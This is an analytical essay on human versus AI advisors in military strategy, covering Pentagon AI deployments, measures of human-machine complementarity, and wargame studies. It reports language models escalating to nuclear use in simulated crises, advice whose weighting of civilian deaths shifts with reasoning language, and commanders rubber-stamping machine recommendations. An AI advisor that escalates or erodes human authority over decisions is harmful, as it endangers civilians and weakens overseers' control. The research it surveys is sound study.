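# Keeping a Human Edge over Automated Strategic Advisors

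## Automated strategic advisors and what an edge over them means

An automated advisory system, or advisor, is software that forecasts events, drafts options or recommends a strategic decision that a person formally takes. A decision is strategic when it sets large aims and commits large resources to them. Examples include whether to reinforce an ally's border, whether to open talks with an enemy and how to divide a fleet between two oceans. Presidents and generals have always relied on advisers for such decisions, and until recently nearly all the advice came from people. Language models, which are programs that learn to analyse and produce text from vast amounts of it, now allow one system to read incoming reports, estimate what an opponent will do and write a plan in response.

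Governments and armed forces have to ask whether people can keep an edge over automated strategic advisors. Those who think they can usually point to judgment (deciding what matters and how much), foresight (forming accurate beliefs about uncertain events before they occur), adaptability (noticing in time that one's understanding of the situation is wrong and revising it) and resilience (continuing to make acceptable decisions when the machine fails). Sceptics reply that these advantages shrink as the software improves. The two camps often argue about different things, because "human advantage" has at least four meanings and people regularly take evidence for one as evidence for another.

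### How a strategic decision is prepared

Armies have staffs because no commander can absorb all the information relevant to a decision. Each staff officer handles part of it and passes conclusions up the chain of command, as a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks explains.

The work usually begins with intelligence: satellite pictures, intercepted messages, embassy reports and other information about what others have and are doing. Analysts turn this into forecasts, such as how likely a neighbour is to attack before winter. Planners then draft courses of action, which are worked-out options for reaching a military or political aim, each with its forces, timing and supplies. The staff compares the options, sometimes in a wargame (a structured simulation of conflict in which players make decisions and see the consequences), and presents them to the leader with a recommendation. The leader accepts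 it, changes it, picks another option or asks the staff for more work. In practice the process is less orderly, and a leader's half-formed preference may shape the options long before the briefing.

Canter (2026), in *Automating the Action Officer*, describes the same path from the point of view of the action officer, the staff member who does the daily work of a security bureaucracy. Canter, who has held that job across the White House, the Pentagon and the intelligence community, splits it into five stages: a requirement arrives, the agency assigns it, someone analyses it, someone produces a deliverable (typically a paper, a course of action or a decision brief), and someone follows it through. Because some requirements arrive by word of mouth or only partly formed, much of the thinking goes into working out what the leader is asking, before there is anything to forecast.

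William Barry and Blair Wilcox describe a case in War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College. In the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, six planners at the headquarters of US Army Europe and Africa had to propose where to put forces along NATO's eastern flank. Four were graduates of the Army's School of Advanced Military Studies, one was an Army strategist and one was a logistics planner. Their commanding general wanted options that would reassure allies and deter any Russian move into NATO territory. The planners had little time to do research or find outside experts, and sometimes worked with just a map and what they already knew. Their first recommendations were often "best guess" estimates.

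Those six people were answering three different kinds of question. How long a brigade needs to cross Poland, for example, can be calculated from road data. How Moscow would interpret the brigade's arrival is a difficult forecast. How much risk of escalation the alliance should accept for the sake of a nervous ally is a choice about values, and somebody has to make it and answer for it. Because all three appear in the same briefing, often in the same sentence, it is easy to assume that a machine that is good at the first is also good at the others.

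### Which steps machines now perform

Barry and Wilcox used the story of the six planners to propose a remedy. Barry, a professor at the War College, had spent ten years developing what they call an artificial-intelligence-enabled strategic advisor. In October 2024, the two recommended such systems for Army planners at corps and theater headquarters, which run large formations and whole regions. The software would supply instant estimates, discuss the escalation risks of stationing troops near an adversary's border, and suggest courses of action to a tired staff.

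Twenty-three two-star generals had already tried the system in a wargame about a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One participant asked how long a mechanized infantry battalion would take to travel from a port to its objective in a column with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The system calculated about six hours and suggested several ways to ease the move. A Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan. In a War College seminar, an instructor asked the system for the three main lessons of the day. While copying them onto the whiteboard, he noticed that the answer had left out two principles and that another needed clarifying.

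This is thin evidence. Barry was reporting on his own invention, the proposal describes no comparison group, and a logistics officer could have answered the battalion question with a calculator. The proposal does offer an early and fairly complete description of what a strategic advisor would do. Within two years the Pentagon had fielded software that did a good part of that work.

The US Department of Defense, which has called itself the Department of War since a 2025 executive order, launched Agent Network in June 2026. An agent here is a program that carries out tasks for a user. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence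 Office leads the project with the US commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America. Officials also expect the agents to recommend courses of action, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, and the first uses are in military decision-making and predictive targeting.

ChatGPT Mil is a more ordinary tool. On 31 August 2026 the Department of War added this version of OpenAI's chatbot to GenAI.mil, its portal for commercial AI products, for "document-heavy unclassified work" that includes planning, policy, logistics and administration. The department built the service to support more than 3 million personnel. Officials confirmed the launch to Vincent the same day (*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Grok model was added alongside it, and Google's Gemini had been there since December 2025. In Nextgov's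 *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official said Northern Command might use it to streamline planning, resource allocation or disaster response, and logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates.

It is hard to tell from outside how much any of this has changed actual decisions. GenAI.mil had more than 1.7 million unique users by the time of the August launch, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*, but that count doesn't show what they used it for. Ten days later, Canter wrote that Pentagon action officers still do essentially what their predecessors did in 1956: make charts, write papers, give briefings and coordinate across offices. Both can be true if people use the portal mostly for routine work such as editing memos.

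In 2026, the early steps between intelligence and decision are generally easier to hand to software than the later ones. Gathering data and assembling briefing slides is the easiest part to hand over, and the War on the Rocks commentary treats it as the natural place to start. Next comes the running estimate, the continuously updated assessment through which each staff section turns raw information into something a commander can use. Synthesizing intelligence and drafting courses of action are harder because they require interpretation, but they also depend on high-volume comparison and constant updating, which software does well. In an Air Force trial at Nellis, an AI system drafted courses of action in under a minute, using data that a vendor had cleaned beforehand. Officers then spend less time producing the analysis and more time looking for what is wrong with it. The commander still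 decides which risks are worth taking and what losses to accept.

Neither deployment is a full strategic advisor. Agent Network serves military commanders, works close to targeting and is advertised as giving answers in seconds, whereas a cabinet might take several weeks to decide whether to go to war. ChatGPT Mil handles only unclassified material, which excludes much of the intelligence such a cabinet would rely on. The announcements support only the narrower claim that machines now perform or share most of the preparatory steps, though not necessarily all in the same setting or at the same level of command.

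How well the agents perform is also in doubt. Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites an argument by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP, that a language model can do only so much computation for each token (the fragment of text it handles at one time), so it must make errors on any task that needs more computation than its tokens allow. The limit is real for a model that answers in one go. But an agent that works through many steps and passes calculations to ordinary software has far more computation available, so the argument is a poor guide to where a fielded system will fail. In the same article, a defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network welcomed the spread of agents but conceded that keeping track of how every one of them performs is a major challenge.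 This seems more worrying, because without knowing how often an advisor is right, nobody can tell whether the people around it are improving on its advice.

### Advisors and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. An advisor produces information or a recommendation, and a person decides whether to act on it. The Department of War makes this distinction for Agent Network, which it says "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The Pentagon also organizes the two separately. Its office for digital technology and AI runs Agent Network, while Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, on plans for a separate autonomous warfare command, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had proposed two months earlier. ChatGPT Mil is even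 further removed from weapons. Officials told Nextgov that they do not want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, and OpenAI considers ChatGPT a poor fit for combat because it needs a network connection and a lot of computing power.

The difference lies more in what people connect the software to than in the software itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wanted contract terms that would stop the Pentagon from using its technology in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. Such terms would be unnecessary if an advisory model could only advise. The Pentagon demanded access for any purpose its leaders deemed lawful, and Vincent reported in August that the dispute kept Claude off GenAI.mil.

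Speed also blurs the line. In May 2026, Stanley (2026), the department's chief digital and AI officer, testified to the House Armed Services Committee that two decision-support systems, Maven Smart System and War Data Platform, had enabled US forces to strike more than 13,000 targets within weeks during Operation Epic Fury. He said targeting timelines had shrunk from days to seconds. These claims come from the office that runs the programmes, but if they are roughly right, an officer could approve every strike and still have only moments to examine what the software proposed.

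Scale AI, which is developing planning agents for the Pentagon, openly wants the commander's role to change. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) proposes moving commanders from being "in the loop", where they review each piece of data, to being "on the loop", where they set the intent and oversee the machine's logic. It describes this as a promotion from data processor to strategist, but the same description would also fit a commander who has stopped looking at individual decisions.

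### Four meanings of a human edge

Suppose, unrealistically, that somebody could mark a hundred strategic decisions right or wrong. Let H be the number a person gets right alone, A the number the advisor gets right alone, and T the number they get right together, with the person making the final choice. Such a team is often called a centaur, a name that comes from chess players who teamed up with computers.

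A person has a *stand-alone edge* if they decide better alone than the advisor does alone (H > A). Most newspaper stories about man against machine are about this kind of edge.

*Added value* means that the person and the advisor together decide better than the advisor alone, so T is greater than A. A stand-alone edge is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A mediocre strategist can add value by knowing something the software lacks, and a brilliant one can make the joint decisions worse than the advisor's own by disagreeing with it when it is right.

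An *edge over rivals* means that one human-led organization outperforms another with similar advisors. The comparison is between the two organizations' values of T, and neither H nor A determines the result. The War on the Rocks commentary points out that Chinese procurement documents describe decision-support systems partly as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in the country's officer corps. If such systems do compensate, an army with better officers may lose some of its lead over China's army even though its own officers are as good as ever.

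*Authority* is the recognized power to choose, question or refuse advice, exercised in practice and not just held formally. The scores don't include it. A leader can have authority and still decide badly, and an organization can decide well even when its leader has lost authority or holds it only in name.

Two further terms describe what happens when a person and an advisor combine. *Augmentation* means that T exceeds H: the person does better with the advisor than without. *Synergy* means that T exceeds both H and A, or

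$$T > \max(H, A).$$

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, give the formal version, which counts errors instead of successes. Write $L_H$, $L_{AI}$ and $L_{HAI}$ for the losses (the measured error) of the person, the system and the team on the same set of cases. The team achieves complementarity when

$$L_{HAI} < \min\{L_H, L_{AI}\}.$$

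They note that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone call the same thing synergy. When the advisor is stronger than the person, added value and synergy coincide, since any team that beats the advisor also beats the person. When the person is stronger, a team can have added value without synergy. For example, with H = 80, A = 60 and T = 70, the person adds value to the advisor but would do better without it.

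### A worked example

A hypothetical leader faces a hundred decisions, each with one right option and one wrong one. Alone, the leader gets 60 right (H = 60). The advisor alone gets 80 (A = 80). Together they get 75 (T = 75).

The advisor helped the leader get fifteen more decisions right, an improvement of a quarter. But accepting every recommendation would have scored 80, so the leader also lowered the advisor's score. The result is augmentation without synergy, and a headline could accurately report either the leader's improvement or the advisor's lower score.

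It helps to look inside the 75. One breakdown that produces these totals has leader and advisor both right on 50 decisions and both wrong on 10. On the other 40 they disagree, and the advisor is right on 30 of those and the leader on 10. Now suppose that the leader overrides the advisor 15 times, an override being a decision by the responsible person to depart from the advisor's recommendation. In 5 of these cases the advisor was wrong and the override rescues the decision. In 10 the advisor was right and the override spoils it. On the remaining 25 disagreements the leader gives way, correctly 20 times and wrongly 5 times. The team's total is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75. Write *r* for rescues and *s* for spoiled decisions, and the sum is

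$$T = A + r - s = 80 + 5 - 10 = 75.$$

So a person raises the team's score exactly when rescues outnumber spoiled decisions. With two options per decision, this means more than half of all overrides have to be right. The leader in the example has some skill at choosing when to override, since a third of these overrides were right, while overrides chosen at random from the 40 disagreements would have been right a quarter of the time. The team still scored lower than the advisor alone.

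There is also a limit to what choosing well can achieve. A leader who chose perfectly between the two answers on every disagreement would get at most 90 decisions right, because both parties start with the same wrong answer on the last 10. Ferrario and colleagues use the word "reliance" only for arrangements like this, in which the final answer must be either the person's or the machine's. They contrast it with a real exchange of information, which can produce an answer that neither party started with. The whiteboard scene at the War College, with three lessons from the software and two additions from the instructor, might resemble such an exchange, although nobody scored the result.

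### How the four senses come apart

An organization can have an edge in one of these senses and lack it in any of the others. The five organizations below are invented. Each has an advisor that scores 80, and so does its rival.

| Organization | H | A | T | Rival's T | Stand-alone edge | Added value | Edge over rivals | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader overrides too often | 60 | 80 | 75 | 70 | no | no | yes | yes |
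| Gifted leader, muddled by advice | 85 | 80 | 78 | 82 | yes | no | no | yes |
| Modest leader who picks overrides well | 60 | 80 | 84 | 88 | no | yes | no | yes |
| Gifted leader who signs everything | 85 | 80 | 80 | 75 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Staff who supply missing facts but cannot refuse the result | 60 | 80 | 84 | 82 | no | yes | yes | no |

The leader who overrides too often is the one from the worked example, facing a rival who overrides even more clumsily. That organization wins its contests because its people do less damage than the rival's. The gifted leader who approves everything the machine recommends has better judgment than the machine but no longer uses it, and still beats the rival. This should trouble anyone who hopes that competition will protect human control. An organization in the position of the first row could gain five decisions in a hundred by approving everything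 instead of overriding, but its leader would then have authority in name only.

Each sense also needs its own test, and a good result on one cannot stand in for another.

Evaluators can test for a stand-alone edge by asking the person and the advisor the same questions separately, before anyone knows the outcomes, and scoring both by the same rule. Both also need the same information, or the test measures access to secrets.

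Measuring added value requires recording both the advisor's recommendation before the person changes it and the final decision, then counting the bad recommendations the person rescued and the good ones they spoiled. The usual comparison, between staff with the tool and staff without it, measures augmentation instead, and the leader in the worked example would have scored very well on it.

Testing for an edge over rivals requires a contest. Two human-led teams with the same advisor can play a series of wargames against each other, then swap people and play again. If the people who were winning keep winning after the swap, they were the cause. If their old organization keeps winning without them, the cause was probably its procedures, its data, or the way it passes on orders.

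A leader's authority over an automated advisor can be observed only when the two disagree. Records should show whether the leader refused any recommendations, whether the organization carried out those refusals, and whether the leader had enough time and information to refuse sensibly. A log with no overrides is ambiguous, because the advisor may be excellent or the leader may be approving its recommendations without reviewing them. An exercise that includes a deliberately flawed recommendation would distinguish the two by testing whether anyone stops it.

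All of this assumes that somebody can mark the decisions as right or wrong, and in strategy often nobody can. Ferrario and colleagues point out that complementarity can be measured only afterwards, against known right answers, so it cannot guide a decision-maker at the time. They also stress that it is relative. If a person is right 20 times in 100 and an advisor 25 times, being right 30 times together counts as synergy, even though they are still wrong 70 times. The total can also hide serious mistakes. A team that gets six more routine decisions right than its advisor, but three more grave ones wrong, would still appear to have improved. The measure also leaves out time. One extra right decision in a hundred may justify three hours' deliberation on each decision about a treaty, but it is worthless if a missile warning takes that long to assess.

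Strategic decisions are also hard to evaluate because each happens only once. When a leader overrides the advisor and reinforces the border, nobody sees what would have happened had the troops stayed home. This is a bigger problem for some parts of the work than for others. A forecast that the neighbour will attack before winter can be checked whatever the staff recommended (unless the response changes the neighbour's mind), so H, A and T have fairly clear values for forecasting. Courses of action can be compared in wargames, where the same crisis can be run many times, though this requires trusting the simulation. But there is no answer key for how much risk is worth taking to reassure an ally, so H, A and T have no values for that part of the decision until somebody chooses what counts as right.

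## Judgment: does better prediction make people more valuable?

One influential reason for expecting people to matter more as advisors improve comes from economics. In *Artificial Intelligence in War*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020) treat a decision as a combination of several ingredients and argue that when machines make one ingredient easy to obtain, the others become more valuable. Their later journal article, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), concludes in its subtitle that AI "increases the importance of humans in war".

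### The argument from cheap prediction

The ingredients of a decision are data, prediction, judgment and action. Goldfarb and Lindsay use "prediction" in the broad statistical sense of filling in missing information, so it covers recognizing an object in a photograph and translating a sentence as well as forecasting a war. Judgment means specifying payoffs, or how good or bad each possible outcome would be. A government exercises judgment when it sets the objectives of a campaign and its rules of engagement.

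The argument has three premises. The first is that machine learning makes prediction better, faster and cheaper. The second is that prediction is useful only with good data and clear judgment, so demand for both rises as prediction gets cheaper, much as cheaper bread raises demand for butter. The third is that both are scarce in war, because battlefield reports are incomplete, enemies plant false ones, and allies disagree about what they are fighting for. The conclusion is that an armed force that relies heavily on machine prediction will need people even more, to decide which data to collect, which predictions to ask for and what to do about them.

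Goldfarb and Lindsay apply this argument differently across military work, depending on how good the data are and how clear the aims are. They expect full automation where data are plentiful and aims are clear, as in logistics and administration. Where aims are clear but data are poor, they consider automation dangerous, since a weapon may fire on the wrong people. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data but difficult aims, so they call for people and machines to work together. Goldfarb and Lindsay give people the advantage in strategy and command, where the data are poor and the aims are difficult.

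They also describe a case in which fewer people are needed. If a leader can say in advance exactly what to do under each condition, one judgment can govern many machine decisions. Human judgment is then as important as ever, but only a few people at the top exercise it. An enemy who cannot beat the predictions has good reason to attack the judgment, for example by spreading disinformation or splitting an alliance.

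Even if all three premises hold, human judgment could become more important because it is scarce while still being poor. Goldfarb and Lindsay themselves cite a large psychological literature on how poorly people judge under pressure. So the argument does not give people a stand-alone edge. It shows that somebody or something has to supply judgment, but it favors people only on the assumption that machines can't.

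### One forecast, two decisions

A small example shows why a forecast cannot settle a decision. A leader has to decide whether to reinforce an ally's border. The advisor puts the chance of an attack this winter at 30%, and everyone accepts the figure. Sending troops has a cost *R*, which includes money and the damage to peace talks, and the country pays it whether or not an attack comes. If an attack comes and the border is weak, the loss is *L*. Assume that reinforcement prevents that loss entirely. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.3 × *L*, and reinforcing is the better choice when

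$$R < 0.3 \times L.$$

Two leaders both put the loss of the border at 100, but they disagree about what the talks are worth.

| | Cost of reinforcing | Expected cost of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader who expects little from the talks | 20 | 30 | reinforce |
| Leader who prizes the talks | 40 | 30 | wait |

Neither leader has made a mistake. They would still disagree if the forecast were revised to 25% or 35%, because they agree only when the chance of attack is below 20% or above 40%. If the advisor recommends reinforcing without stating a value for *R*, its recommendation already implies an answer to their dispute.

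The example also shows a weakness in the comparison with bread and butter. Suppose the advisor could predict perfectly each autumn whether an attack was coming. Both leaders would reinforce if it was (20 and 40 are both less than 100) and wait if it wasn't, so their different rankings would no longer affect what they did. Only a leader who thought reinforcement worse than losing the border would still act differently. Very good prediction can therefore replace judgment as well as raise demand for it. But as long as strategic forecasts stay well short of certainty, leaders' rankings will determine many decisions.

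### Nuclear crises played by language models

Language models produce recommendations as readily as forecasts. Any recommendation implicitly assigns weights to the possible outcomes, whether or not anyone specified them. Researchers have looked for these weights mainly in simulated nuclear crises.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the early Cold War rivals. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each side assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The two sides moved simultaneously, choosing from 30 options, described only in words, that ranged from complete surrender to strategic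 nuclear war. To imitate accidents, the software sometimes replaced a chosen action at the nuclear levels with a more extreme one, and only the side that had chosen the action was told.

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. Claude crossed that threshold in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. Models reached full strategic nuclear war only three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose slightly less extreme options, and the accident rule escalated them to full strategic war. Eight of the 30 options involved conceding something, and no model picked one, even when it was losing.

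The game's rules explain part of these alarming figures. The side that took the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two moves, and territory decided the winner. Civilian deaths did not affect the score. In one scenario, players were told that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in several others they were warned that backing down would bring disaster. A model that fired was therefore partly following a ranking of outcomes that Payne had written into the game. No human teams played the game, so nobody knows how often people would have fired under the same rules.

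GPT-5.2's results are harder to explain by the rules. In games without a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold only 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against the other models. Since the scoring penalized restraint, the model seems to have applied some priorities of its own, which Payne suspects came from training on human approval. In games with a deadline, it crossed the threshold every time and won six of eight. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, some of them about national survival, so the deadlines may not fully explain the change. Even so, a government that had tested this advisor only in crises without a deadline would have badly misjudged how it acts under one.

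### Changing the objective

League and Dawson, in a 2026 essay in War on the Rocks, describe games that came out differently. They put two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, into a crisis over an old border dispute and let the AI players set their own agendas. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the players again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they gave Red an explicit objective, to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear use followed.

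League and Dawson suggest that escalation comes from the objectives in a game rather than a model's disposition. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie instead blame training texts full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy. League and Dawson concede that a few runs of three set-ups are not enough to decide between the two explanations. Their players also wrote moves freely, whereas Payne's picked from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference mattered. If they are right about objectives, the result supports Goldfarb and Lindsay, because the decisive step was a person's choice of Red's objectives.

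A small change of instructions can also make a model less likely to escalate. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused a wargame in which eight simulated nations choose from 27 actions a day for 14 days, and each action raises or lowers an escalation score. Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, played all eight nations and averaged 6.37. When the instructions asked each nation to write private thoughts about de-escalation before acting, the average fell by 57%, to 2.76. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, reduced the score by 48%. Adding a short summary of what scholars know about escalation reduced it by only 8%.

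Giving the model a summary of knowledge about escalation hardly changed its conduct, but asking it to think about avoiding escalation did. This is roughly what one would expect if the problem lay in how the model weighed outcomes rather than in how it predicted them. The evidence is limited to ten runs per condition with one weak model. Elbaum and Panter note that their set-up cannot measure whether the nations achieved their objectives. A nation that gave in to every demand would therefore have scored very well, although few governments would consider that good judgment.

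### How steady the weights are

The weights an advisor gives to different outcomes are of little use to a leader if they change for no good reason. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, tested for such changes by varying the language of reasoning while keeping the facts the same. A model advises a nuclear-armed state against an opponent that has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate. In one version, the state is certain to win anyway, so the strike gains it almost nothing. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality. Told to reason in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of 30 runs. With the same English prompt but an instruction to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%.

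The likely consequences were the same in both conditions, so better prediction had nothing to correct. The difference was in the weight given to killing people. In a separate comparison without the instruction about reasoning, Japanese answers often mentioned a moral cost, and English answers did so less often. The pattern is far from universal, since five of the nine models launched in most runs in every language. Touchent also presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because some models refused to answer a direct question about a nuclear strike. Still, no defence minister would want the software's working language to affect how much value its advice places on a foreign city.

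A much larger test found that models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 expert-written scenarios, varied the country that the model was advising, and asked every version five times with the answer options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, the share of responses that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. That might reflect prejudice or a reasonable reading of North Korea's position, and the study's design makes it impossible to determine which. Several of the researchers work for Scale AI, which develops such advisors, though the findings do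 not make these products look good.

Rates of 8 to 23% aren't directly comparable with Payne's 95%, which is for whole games. An advisor with an 8% chance of choosing a nuclear option on each of 15 independent turns, about the length of his average game, would choose one at least once in 71% of games. At 23% per turn, it would do so in 98% of games. Real turns aren't independent, and the benchmark's rates include threats, so this is only a rough guide to how small tendencies add up in a long crisis.

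Few of these studies gave people the same test. An early exception is *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), which compared human experts with models in a two-move wargame about a conflict between the United States and China. The two groups agreed on about half of 21 possible actions and differed systematically on the rest, and the simulated players did not reproduce the effects of a player's background or personal preferences. Those models are long out of date, so the result is now only of historical interest. The comparison is still worth repeating, because without human scores we can't tell whether a model with a 43% rate of self-agreement is less consistent than people are.

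### The dispute over intuition

Some defenders of human judgment appeal to intuition, an experienced commander's sense of what to do before being able to explain why. Gary Klein found support for this kind of intuition in field studies of firefighters, nurses, pilots and soldiers. An expert firefighter arriving at a fire recalls a similar one, checks whether what worked then would work now, and considers another option if it wouldn't. This process is fast and, in the best experts, very effective.

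Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras of the US Army War College think that defence policy leans on this idea far too heavily. In War Room's *Meat Versus Machines*, they contrast Klein's work with that of Paul Meehl, who compared clinicians' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas and found that the formulas did as well or better. They use three conditions from Daniel Kahneman to explain why some experts deserve trust and others don't. The environment must be regular enough to learn from, the expert must have practised in it repeatedly, and feedback must be quick and clear. Wars rarely meet any of these conditions, and people who decide badly in them may die before they can learn from it. Experts also often reach a different conclusion when they see the same data again.

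Hill and Gerras consider two other versions of the appeal to intuition. One relies on gut feelings that evolved for survival. These are quick but full of biases, and leaders tend to fall back on them when they know least. The other holds that people have spiritual access to truth. Hill and Gerras think this belief cannot guide research because no test could count against it.

Hill and Gerras argue persuasively against the assumption that human intuition must be superior. Their argument is less persuasive as a case that a machine would decide better. Meehl's formulas could draw on records of how earlier cases had turned out. No such record exists for nuclear crises between great powers, so a machine has little feedback to learn from, just as a general does. Hill and Gerras answer that newer systems need few examples and can survive their mistakes. But a system trained in a simulation learns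 what the simulation rewards, which can be far from what a government wants, as Payne's scoring rule shows.

Meehl's contest was about predictions, but intuition isn't only a way of predicting. Payne suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and that models may discuss nuclear war so calmly because they lack that fear. He also raises the possibility that the world has simply been lucky for 80 years. If fear did help, it did so by making nuclear war feel unbearable, however likely it was. A leader's dread may therefore be a good reason to think hard about the harm war would do, even if it is a poor guide to whether war is coming.

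### Picking out what mattered in Global 21

Judgment also includes recognizing which of many events matter. The US Naval War College tested AI on this in Global 21, the largest wargame it had ever run. The game was for the Pacific Fleet and involved more than 700 participants over nine 20-hour days. Analysts fed its records into MAGE, an AI system from the Air Force Wargaming Institute, and asked for key findings on the game's research questions. They kept MAGE's findings separate from their own, then compared the two. They also tried various language models on the college's secure network.

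*Rethinking Wargame Design and Analysis in the Modern Age*, by Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, reports that the tools were much better at describing the game than at judging what was important in it. A tool might record an action correctly but miss that it mattered because of something happening elsewhere, or because of the enemy's response several turns later. An experienced analyst knows that losing one unit may matter less than losing a particular capability. The tools also had trouble combining slides, spreadsheets and written notes, and could produce accurate summaries that together did not give an accurate account of the game.

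This is closer to real staff work than a multiple-choice question about nuclear war, and it favours people. But Compton and colleagues report their experience without scores, and do not say how many findings the machine and the analysts shared, or who was right where they differed. They also warn against extending their findings to other tools. They partly blame their own records, in which different adjudicators described the same engagement under different names. Human analysts could sort this out because they knew the scenario and the people who had written the notes. Compton and colleagues propose using a common identifier for every unit and keeping a time-stamped record of each decision with its reasons. People's advantage may not last long, since it depends partly on inconsistent records.

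### Skill and the choice of ends

The word "judgment" refers to two activities here. Goldfarb and Lindsay used it in 2020 to mean specifying payoffs. In its account of their 2022 article, Georgia Tech describes judgment as determining the best way to act in line with goals and values. The second activity takes the goals as given. It is a skill that people have in different degrees, and machines may come to match them at it.

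In the border example, suppose a leader has reinforced allies when the chance of attack was 25% and held back when it was 15%. If the cases were otherwise alike, the leader considers sending troops somewhere between 15 and 25% as bad as losing the border. An advisor with a record of both decisions can infer that the leader would reinforce at 30%. With enough such cases, it might apply the leader's ranking more consistently than a tired leader would. Picking out the important events in a wargame is also a skill of this kind, because the organizers have already said what they want to find out. Evaluators can test such skills by having experienced people carefully decide a set of cases, then checking how often the advisor gives the same answers.

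Hardly anyone publishes such tests for foreign policy. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, screened 79,954 records of research published since 2018, mostly by title and abstract, and identified 12 relevant papers. Governments may have done more in secret. The subject is also hard to test because diplomacy has no fixed list of possible moves, states hide their intentions, and a government may want security, legitimacy, trade and re-election all at once. Pozniak and Sania propose testing narrower tasks separately and leaving people to combine the results. They also observe that defining success is "partly a political act", so giving an advisor a single score for good statecraft involves taking a political position.

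Choosing goals is different, because there is no correct answer to check the choice against. A machine can assign a value to the peace talks and may argue for it better than any minister, but that value becomes the country's only when someone with the authority to adopt it does so and answers for it. People keep this role because of their position, not their skill. They can also lose it without noticing. If a leader accepts a recommendation without asking how much value the talks were given, that value will depend on the developer's training, the wording of a prompt or perhaps the language the model reasons in.

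Skill and ends are harder to separate in practice, because people often discover what they want by looking at the options. The general whose six planners had to protect NATO's eastern flank could hardly have ranked every risk before seeing a map with brigades on it. Whoever drafts the options therefore has some influence over the ends, and when an automated advisor drafts them, the software gains part of that influence. One partial safeguard is to have the advisor report when its recommendation would change. In the border case, it would recommend reinforcing if sending troops is less than 30% as bad as losing the border, and the leader would make that comparison.

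## Foresight: who predicts better, and how far ahead

The two leaders in the border example accepted the advisor's forecast of a 30% chance of attack. A government that distrusts this forecast can ask its own analysts for another, but that makes sense only if the analysts predict better than the software or have information the software lacks.

Almost all the evidence on foresight is about forecasting, which is a different skill from imagining possibilities. Forecasting means putting a probability on the answer to a defined question, such as "Will the neighbour's army cross the border before 1 March?" But somebody has to think of the question first. A staff that forecasts border crossings superbly may still be caught out when the neighbour cuts the ally's undersea cables instead, because nobody thought to ask about cables.

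### The horizon argument

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over by playing* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman gave a reason to expect people to remain competitive at long-range strategy, even against far more capable software. They were responding to the fear that an AI system with long-term goals could overpower humanity, but much of their argument is about prediction and applies equally well to a general staff.

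Outcomes become more uncertain the further ahead one looks. Up to a point, a forecaster can compensate with more data and better analysis. But many real systems are chaotic, in the loose sense that small differences grow until they dominate the outcome. Beyond some horizon, even a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, such as assuming that things will turn out as they usually do. Barak and Edelman think that much of long-term strategy lies beyond that horizon. They conclude that better information processing would help an engineer a great deal but a chief executive much less.

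Weather forecasts, the standard example, have improved enormously but still become random about 15 days out, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Greater skill adds little time when errors grow exponentially. Suppose that any error in a forecaster's picture of a crisis doubles every two months, and that the forecast becomes useless once the error reaches a certain size. A forecaster who starts with a tenth of the error gets about 6.6 more months of useful forecasts, because an error needs 3.3 doublings to grow tenfold. Starting with a hundredth of the error adds only another 6.6 months.

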